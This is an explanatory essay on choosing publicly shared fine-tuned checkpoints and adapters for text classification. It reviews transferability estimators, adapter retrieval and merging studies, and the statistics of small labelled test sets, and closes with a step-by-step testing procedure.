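Similarity between datasets predicted transfer better in a study where the labels could not conflict. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines detectors that classify sentences as written by a person or by a language model. A detector trained on one model's writing has to catch another's, which is direct transfer with the same two labels. To measure how similar two models' writing was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell them apart, using 5,000 sentences from each. The more mistakes it made, the more similar the writing was. Its error rate correlated at 0.755 with the share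 of the second model's sentences caught by a detector trained on the first. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's writing overlapped with that of Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B, and detectors transferred better between them.

A correlation of 0.755 accounts for about 57% of the variation, which is enough to rank candidates roughly. The classifier is a practical measure related to the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' formula, and neither needs target labels. It works here because whether a machine wrote a sentence is a matter of fact, whereas hate speech labels and star ratings depend on rules that can differ even when the texts look alike.

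Rough human judgement of similarity can also predict transfer well. In the entity-matching matrix, transfer was nearly always positive between product datasets and always negative from products to academic papers.

### Estimators built for a second round of training

Most research on predicting transfer concerns intermediate-task training. Vu and colleagues studied 33 tasks in more than 3,000 combinations of tasks and training-set sizes, and concluded that no single factor, such as dataset size or task similarity, predicted the gain from transfer in all their settings.

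Their second measure, TaskEmb, does use the labels. They fine-tune BERT on a dataset and then ask how sensitive its answers are to each weight θ_i:

F_i = (1/n) × Σ (∂ log P(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

The sum runs over the n labelled examples, and P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label y of text x. A weight with a large F_i matters a lot for the task, since a small change to it would change that probability sharply. The F values form the dataset's embedding, and two datasets that depend on the same weights get a high similarity. In Vu and colleagues' tests, choosing the most similar dataset usually gave a better source than choosing the largest.

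TaskEmb chose sources much less well with RoBERTa than with BERT. *What to Pre-Train on?* covers 42 source and 11 target tasks, and with RoBERTa 53% of the 462 pairs led to a gain and 44% to a loss. The researchers scored each method by *regret*, which is how far its picks fall short of the best source. If the best source would give 80% on the target and the best of the method's top k picks gives 76%, the regret at k is 4/80, or 5%. For a single pick, TaskEmb's average regret was 3.5% with BERT and 18.2% with RoBERTa, where picking at random gave 14.1%. Averaging the outputs of a ready-made sentence-embedding model, which takes little compute and needs no labels, gave 3.1% with BERT and 4.5% with RoBERTa. A simpler rule, preferring sources of the same task type as the target, improved the rankings in 77 of 99 comparisons.

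In *Less is More*, Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik (2024) looked for a way to predict transfer that would work on a large public collection. They used 1,553 source datasets from Hugging Face's hub and eight target datasets with 1,000 training examples each. LogME, one of the best existing methods, runs the target texts through every source model and estimates how well a linear model could predict the target labels from the outputs. This requires downloading every source model, which is a lot of data when there are thousands.

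An Embedding Space Map replaces a fine-tuned model with a single matrix that approximates how fine-tuning on a source dataset changed the base model's outputs. For BERT, the matrix has under 0.6 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the full model. The target texts go through the base model once, and each source's matrix then transforms the outputs.

| Method | What it uses | Regret at 5, classification targets | Regret at 5, regression targets |
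|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | every source model, target labels | 0.12% | 1.64% |
| LEEP | every source model, target labels | 0.12% | – |
| LogME with Embedding Space Maps | one matrix per source, target labels | 1.91% | 4.69% |
| Vocabulary overlap | the texts of both datasets | 1.80% | 11.24% |
| TextEmb | the texts of both datasets | 6.73% | 11.10% |
| TaskEmb | a model fine-tuned on each dataset, all labels | 13.08% | 3.02% |

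Counting the tokens two datasets share did about as well as the new method on classification, but far worse on regression, where the model predicts a number. The maps are about ten times faster than LogME and take up much less space. But their top-ranked choice brought no significant gain, or a slight loss, on three of the eight targets. Schulte and colleagues advise using such rankings to make a shortlist.

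*Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results. It tested 13 sources on 10 targets with the language model T5 and scored rankings of the sources with nDCG, which is 100 for a perfect order. A random order scored 77.89, so an nDCG of 80 is only slightly better than chance. The best of the four existing methods scored 81.85. The average target score was 77.2 without any source training. Training on a random source first added 0.38 points, and using the best selection method to choose the source added about 0.9.

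### Why these estimators fit direct transfer badly

A sentiment model with its two labels swapped would misclassify nearly every review if applied directly, but it would be an excellent starting point for further training on reviews, which would quickly correct the swap. LogME would probably give it a high score because the model's outputs still separate praise from complaint.

LogME and LEEP also need labelled target texts. They save a lot of work in intermediate-task training, where the alternative is to fine-tune every source model again. Direct transfer involves no further fine-tuning, so anyone with labelled target texts that share the checkpoint's output space can measure its accuracy on them. Only methods that work without target labels, such as text similarity, offer an advantage over this test.

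More recent studies have mostly kept to the original problem. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) retests TaskEmb-style measures, still with BERT and intermediate-task training. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it includes image datasets that share the same 345 categories and differ only in the kind of image, although the models were still trained further on the target. LogME was among the best predictors of the final score on these datasets, after doing poorly in an experiment where the datasets differed in other ways. PACTran, which best predicted relative performance in that other experiment, correlated negatively with relative performance in this one. How well an estimator predicts one kind of transfer is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts another, even within images.

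Adapter routing is closer to what a user of public checkpoints does, because the chosen adapters get no further training. Dhasade and colleagues' system chose from 1,567 public adapters on Hugging Face and did about as well as competing systems that chose from 48 carefully made adapters. Adding the 48 to the public pool gave nearly the same results as using the 48 alone, so the system could pick good adapters from a large and uneven collection. It needed validation examples from the target task when no adapter for that task existed.

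D Souza and colleagues' method needs no further training. It runs examples of each adapter's training data through that adapter and averages the results, then runs a new question through the adapters and looks for the closest match. Earlier methods without training either compared texts inside the base model, before any adapter was applied, or measured only how strongly each adapter responded. When the question's own adapter was withheld, the new method had the highest average score among methods of this kind. This supports using similarity to choose between adapters, but it doesn't show that the single nearest adapter would beat the base model.

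### Narrowing the choice

For a user without target labels, the most defensible first step is to keep only sources with the same type of task and, as far as the documentation shows, the same labelling rule. The user can then roughly rank the remaining sources by how similar their texts are to the target texts. The detector study suggests that this works best where the labels are a matter of fact, and the entity-matching results suggest that even distinguishing products from academic papers is useful.

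Source accuracy is useful only as a last step, for choosing between models fine-tuned on the same data, and only when they differ by more than the noise between runs. It is a poor way to choose between source datasets. A good score on a third dataset shows that a checkpoint isn't broken, but in Boglioni and colleagues' experiments a checkpoint could score well on a third dataset and perform at chance on a fourth. TaskEmb depends too much on the base model to recommend, and a checkpoint with a high LogME score can still give the wrong label.

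None of these methods predicts whether a particular checkpoint will beat its base model. Nearly all of them would rate McCoy's 100 classifiers about the same, since the classifiers share a task, a source dataset and a base model, and their source scores are within about a point of each other. Telling the classifiers apart required the kind of examples they would fail on, so even a small labelled sample from the target dataset is more useful than any of the predictors.

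## Reusing publicly shared checkpoints without curation

Anyone can upload a checkpoint to a public hub without showing how well it works on other datasets. Du and colleagues counted more than 106,000 text-classification models on Hugging Face's hub, and Dhasade and colleagues found over 2,300 adapters there for Llama-2-7B alone. Most people who need a classifier can't test more than a handful of them.

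### What the hub shows

The hub lets a user filter models by task and base model and sort them by downloads or likes. These counts measure popularity, which may have little to do with how well a model labels the user's texts. Uploaders decide what to write on a model's page. The card for the DistilBERT sentiment classifier has a test score and a warning about bias, while the classifier that Du and colleagues examined had no documentation. Dhasade and colleagues designed their system assuming that owners of public adapters rarely share the training data, because they treat it as proprietary or private.

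In *Where to start?* (2022), Choshen, Venezian and colleagues downloaded 66 models they found by searching the hub for RoBERTa-base. They knew little about how each model had been trained beyond what its name suggested. They fine-tuned every model again on 14 English classification datasets and compared it with plain RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data. Only 12 of the 66 beat plain RoBERTa on average. The averages ranged from 5.9 points worse to 3.0 points better, and the best model had already been trained on about 40 datasets.

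The names were a poor guide to the results:

| Name on the hub | Average change against plain RoBERTa, in points |
|---|---|
| textattack/roberta-base-imdb | −0.40 |
| aypan17/roberta-base-imdb | −1.86 |
| aychang/roberta-base-imdb | −5.91 |
| cross-encoder/stsb-roberta-base | +2.82 |
| sentence-transformers/stsb-roberta-base | −5.84 |

Going by their names, the first three were all trained on IMDB film reviews, yet one barely lowered the score and another lowered it by nearly six points. The last two were both trained on the STS Benchmark's sentence pairs and differ by almost nine points. They were built for different uses, which may explain the gap. A cross-encoder reads both sentences together, while a sentence-transformers model turns each sentence into a separate list of numbers.

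To avoid fine-tuning all 66 models for every new dataset, Choshen and colleagues ranked them once. They kept each model's weights fixed, trained only a new classification head on MNLI, and sorted the models by score. This ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking by average gain on the 14 datasets. The top-ranked model scored 2.33 points lower on average than the best model for each dataset, and 12 points lower on one of them. Fine-tuning the top three and keeping the best reduced the average gap to 0.34 points and the largest to 1.62. Models that have already learned from MNLI tend to rank higher with this method, but they were also among the best starting points.

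Most of the 66 models were worse starting points than plain RoBERTa, even though further training on the target dataset's labels could correct their errors. All of these scores come after that training, so they don't show how the models would do in direct transfer.

### Retrieving one adapter for an unseen task

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) came closer to direct transfer in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, although they trained the adapters themselves. They added small trainable layers to T5-3B, a three-billion-weight model from Google, and trained 296 versions, each on one dataset with one wording of the prompt. Their comparison model, T0-3B, had been trained on nearly all of the same datasets at once.

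To choose an adapter for a new dataset, the researchers used 32 unlabelled texts from it. They had already stored 100 training examples for each adapter as sentence embeddings. They matched each of the 32 texts to the most similar stored example, then used the adapter with the most matches to label the whole dataset. The table gives accuracy on 11 datasets that none of the adapters had trained on, and separately on two of them, RTE and CB, which are both natural language inference datasets.

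| Model | Average of 11 datasets | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B | 51.4 | 60.6 | 48.8 |
| The adapter with the best average, used for everything | 54.6 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| The retrieved adapter | 53.5 | 64.0 | 43.6 |
| The best adapter for each dataset | 63.4 | 70.3 | 70.1 |

Only seven of the 296 adapters beat T0-3B on average. The best was trained on Cosmos QA, a set of questions about everyday situations that also helped in Pruksachatkun and colleagues' experiments. But it scored only 49.5% on RTE, about the same as guessing between the two possible answers. Retrieval did better than T0-3B on average and on RTE but worse on CB.

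The last row shows that a perfect choice of adapters could add about ten points over retrieval. Jang and colleagues picked those adapters by their scores on the test data, so some of that gain is luck. The comparison with T0-3B also doesn't show whether transfer was positive, since T0-3B is a fine-tuned model rather than the base model.

### 1,567 adapters that nobody had selected

In January 2026, Dhasade and colleagues tested their two-stage retrieval system, LoRAuter, on a real public collection. They used all 1,567 Llama-2-7B adapters on the hub with a rank of 64 or less, without screening them for quality.

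In the first stage, which happens once, the researchers collected up to 200 labelled examples for each of 48 tasks, tried the adapters on them, and recorded the best adapter for each task. Trying every adapter on every example would take up to 15 million answers (1,567 × 200 × 48), so they also tested a knockout method, which runs all the adapters on a few examples, drops the weakest, and tests the rest on more. It came very close to the same result with less than half as many answers.

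The second stage happens for each new question. LoRAuter compares the question with the average embedding of each task's examples and finds the three most similar tasks. It then runs the recorded adapters for those tasks together, with weights based on the similarities s:

weight of task i = exp(s_i / 0.2) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.2), summed over the three tasks

If the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the weights are 55%, 33% and 12%.

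Dhasade and colleagues reported each score as a percentage of the score of the oracle, the adapter trained on the question's own task. They tested the system when it had both that adapter and the task's labelled examples, when it had only the examples, and when it had neither.

| Pool of adapters | Own adapter and examples | Examples only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 adapters trained for the study | 101.2 | 92.7 | 88.4 |
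| 1,567 public adapters | – | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| Both pools together | 100.2 | 91.4 | 89.6 |

On unseen tasks, the public pool came within 2.7 points of the curated one, a good result for adapters with unknown training data.

The 89.6 for the public pool with examples is doubtful, though, and it matters because it applies to a user who has labelled some texts and is looking for a checkpoint. Dhasade and colleagues also list scores for ten groups of tasks. Averaging these reproduces the 92.7 and 88.4 for the curated pool but gives about 86 and 81 for the public pool, and two of their tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which situation. The 86 fits the reported 85.7 for unseen tasks, but neither figure fits 89.6. That score also appears in the bottom right of the table, so it may be a copying error. If 81 is correct, having examples from the target task made the choice of public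 adapters worse overall, mainly because of lower scores on translation and other text-writing tasks.

### What the result means for classification

The 48 tasks include translation, writing text from structured data and answering factual questions. Only three of the ten groups are clearly text classification. The public figures below use the column order that reproduces the 85.7.

| Task group | Own adapter | Curated pool, one adapter | Curated pool, three combined | Public pool, three combined |
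|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Paraphrase | 63.5 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 38.5 |
| Inference | 73.1 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 69.6 |
| All ten groups, % of own adapter | 100 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 85.7 |

Combining three adapters beat using one by 6.6 points overall, but almost none of that gain came from classification. The largest part came from reading-comprehension questions that need common sense, where accuracy rose from 19% to 39%. With the 13B version of Llama 2, combining adapters raised accuracy on paraphrases from 53.5% to 59%, but again made little difference on sentiment or inference.

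The public pool did badly on paraphrases. On MRPC, one of the four paraphrase datasets, the system scored 34% on a yes-or-no question. Each dataset has only 50 test texts, but random guessing would score that low less than 2% of the time, so the system was probably worse than chance. A user who saw only the overall score of 85.7% would not expect such a low score on MRPC.

On inference tasks, the public adapters beat the curated ones, possibly because some had already been trained on the target tasks. Dhasade and colleagues could withhold the adapter trained on the target task from the curated pool, but they couldn't do this reliably for the public pool because they didn't know what those adapters had been trained on. The tasks were unseen in the sense that LoRAuter had no examples of them. But MNLI, one of the ten inference sets, is among the most widely used datasets for fine-tuning, so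 some public adapters may well have been trained on it.

These adapters scored 89% to 91% on sentiment, but they may have added nothing, because Yang and colleagues found that plain Llama 2 was already good at the task.

### The missing base score

Dhasade and colleagues do not report a score for Llama 2 without an adapter, so we can't tell from their results whether transfer was positive or negative. D Souza and colleagues do report one, for tasks outside a similar pool of 48 curated adapters, and compare seven ways of choosing adapters. The table shows the plain model's accuracy and the range of accuracy across the seven methods.

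| Test | Llama 2 7B, no adapter | With adapters | Llama 2 13B, no adapter | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (seven reasoning tasks) | 39.3 | 36.2–40.5 | 41.1 | 35.2–45.8 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 30.2 | 42.3–49.3 | 38.1 | 52.0–56.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 2.3–4.6 | 0.0 | 2.1–5.3 |

On the reasoning tasks, five of the seven methods did worse than using no adapter with the 7B model, while five of the seven did better with the 13B model. The 7B scores are also close to what guessing would give. Five of the seven tasks have two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got nothing right on the other two would average about 36%.

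The gains on MMLU are much larger, but the metric may inflate them. D Souza and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. A plain model that gives the right answer in different words gets no credit, and the zeros on school mathematics suggest that this happened. Sun and Dredze's base model scored zero for a similar reason under free generation. Comparing the probabilities that each model assigns to the permitted answers would show how much of the improvement goes beyond learning the answer format.

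### Combining adapters

A user who can't tell which of three checkpoints is good might combine them. An invented example shows how this can help. Take a favourable review and let the score be the model's preference for "positive" over "negative", so that any score above zero gives the right label. The base model scores +0.2. Two good adapters would add 1.0 and 0.8, and a bad one would subtract 2.1. Used alone, the bad adapter gives −1.9 and the wrong label. If each adapter has a weight of one third, the total change is (1.0 + 0.8 − 2.1) / 3, or −0.1, and the score of +0.1 still gives the right label. (In a real network the changes don't simply add up, because each layer works on the output of the one before.)

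Averaging also weakens the good adapters, since either of them alone would have scored at least +1.0. It corrects for a bad adapter only if that adapter is in the minority and its weight is small enough. If the bad adapter belongs to the most similar task and gets the 55% weight from the earlier example, the change is −0.73 and the label is wrong. Averaging doesn't cancel a fault that the adapters share, such as treating long reviews as negative. LoRAuter is partly protected from bad adapters because its first stage keeps only the best one for each task, so its results are weak evidence about combining untested adapters.

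Merging goes a step further and puts the changes into a single set of weights:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + … + change K)

With λ = 1/K this is a plain average. Merging adds no computation when the model runs, but the same mixture is used for every text. If one adapter raises a weight by 0.6 and another lowers it by 0.6, the changes cancel in the merged model, which researchers call interference.

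Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that the checkpoints that do best alone can be the worst to merge. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on seven language tasks with LoRA and merged the seven adapters in several ways. After 2,048 training steps, the adapters averaged 81.9% on their own tasks. The best merged model scored 68.6% and used adapters trained for only 128 steps. Merging the 2,048-step adapters with the same method gave a score 9.9 points lower.

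Their explanation is that long training mostly makes a model memorise hard or odd examples. In their image experiments, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss after the first 100 steps. The weight changes that fit such examples are specific to one task and conflict with the changes for other tasks. The examples that the separate models got right but the merged model got wrong were disproportionately hard ones.

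Horoi and colleagues trained their own models rather than downloading them, but their finding matters for a model hub because uploaders have an incentive to publish the version that scores best on their own test set, which is often the one trained longest. Horoi and colleagues recommend publishing an earlier checkpoint as well. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, merging adapters also did not improve average accuracy on unseen tasks, and neither team's evidence suggests that merging can safely replace testing.

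A newer method, described in *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (Evans, Etheridge and colleagues, 2026), uses data to set the mixing weights. It chooses a separate coefficient for each row of each adapter's weight change, so that the merged model's outputs are as close as possible to the desired ones on a set of calibration texts. Because an equal average is one of the mixtures it can choose, it should do at least as well as averaging on those texts, apart from approximation errors. With labelled target texts, it could in principle give a harmful adapter coefficients near zero. Evans and colleagues also found that merging a few selected layers kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning, while merging all of them could add errors. The user would need other labelled texts to test the result, because the coefficients would overfit the calibration texts.

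### How much 200 labelled texts can show

Testing a checkpoint can reveal what its name or model card doesn't show. In Dhasade and colleagues' curated pool, the Llama-2-7B adapter trained on RTE scored 56% on RTE's test texts, while the adapter that had done best on the labelled RTE examples scored 86%. Across all ten groups, choosing the adapter by its score on up to 200 examples gave 104.4% of the oracle's performance with the 7B model, where the oracle is the adapter made for the task.

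A small test is imprecise, however. If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test has n randomly drawn texts, about 95% of such tests give a score within this distance of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a true accuracy of 80%, the margins are:

| Labelled texts | Margin either way, in points |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 |
| 50 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 5.5 |
| 800 | 2.8 |

With 200 labeled texts, a classifier that is right 80% of the time could easily score 75% or 85%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many labels.

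The margins apply to one classifier chosen in advance. Trying many and keeping the best biases the winning score upward, because that score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 1,567 adapters all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently. Each has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting at least 178 of 200 texts right, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 54%. The best score is about 178 on average, or 89%, so the test overstates the winner's accuracy by about nine points.

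| Equally good candidates, all at 80% | Average score of the best on 200 texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,567 | 89% |

Real models tend to fail on the same difficult texts, which makes the bias smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. If 1,567 adapters agreed as often as McCoy's 100 BERT classifiers, about 93% of the time, the best of them would beat their shared average by a little over four points on 200 texts. Adapters from many uploaders probably agree less, so the bias for a hub search would fall between four and nine points. It would also be smaller if a few candidates were much better than the rest, because fewer could then rank first by luck.

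Jang and colleagues chose the best adapter for each dataset and scored it on the same texts, so its score has this bias. Dhasade and colleagues avoided it by scoring their chosen adapters on separate texts.

### A procedure for testing a checkpoint

The arithmetic suggests testing few candidates, and testing the winner again on texts that played no part in choosing it. For someone who can label 400 texts, a reasonable procedure is:

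1. **Make a shortlist.** Filter by task type and labelling rule, rank by similarity of texts, and keep twenty or fewer.
2. **Check the labels.** Run several unmistakable texts for each label through each checkpoint. This catches label-order errors and labels that mean something else.
3. **Label the sample first.** Draw 400 texts at random from those that the classifier will have to handle, and label them before running any model, so that its answers can't influence the labelling. Split them at random into two halves.
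4. **Compare on the first half.** Run the shortlist, the base model with an instruction alone, and the base model with a few worked examples from outside the 400. Use the same metric and the same way of reading off the label for all of them. Include the score for always giving the commonest label.
5. **Score the finalists once on the second half.** Run only the best checkpoint and the best prompted model. These are the scores to report.

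A checkpoint with a classification head has no prompted base model, so step 4 needs a current language model instead, if cost and privacy allow.

An invented example shows why step 5 matters. A shop tests 20 sentiment checkpoints. On the first 200 comments, the prompted base model gets 154 right (77%) and the best checkpoint gets 170 (85%). On the second 200, the base model gets 156 right (78%) and the checkpoint gets 162 (81%). On those second 200, the checkpoint fixes 20 of the base model's errors and makes 14 new ones. If it made no real difference, the net change would have a standard deviation of about √(20 + 14), or 5.8 comments, so a gain of six could easily be chance. The eight-point lead on the first 200 was mostly luck, because the shop chose the highest scorer of 20 on those same comments. At this rate of changed answers, a true three-point gain would need about 750 comments to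 reach two standard deviations.

The shop could label more comments or keep the prompted model, which needs no download. Comparing the two models on the same comments is already efficient. If each model had labelled a different set of 200 comments, the standard deviation of the difference would have been about 8 comments instead of 5.8.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. If 5% of comments are complaints about safety, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. If a classifier finds eight of the ten, its recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. A shop that cares mainly about those comments should collect and label extra ones, and keep them separate from the random sample so they don't distort the overall accuracy.

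If no checkpoint beats the base model, the first 200 labeled texts can still serve as worked examples in the prompt or as training data for further fine-tuning, which greatly improved Shubeli and colleagues' hate-speech checkpoints. The second 200 should be kept out of training so that they can be used to test the resulting classifier.
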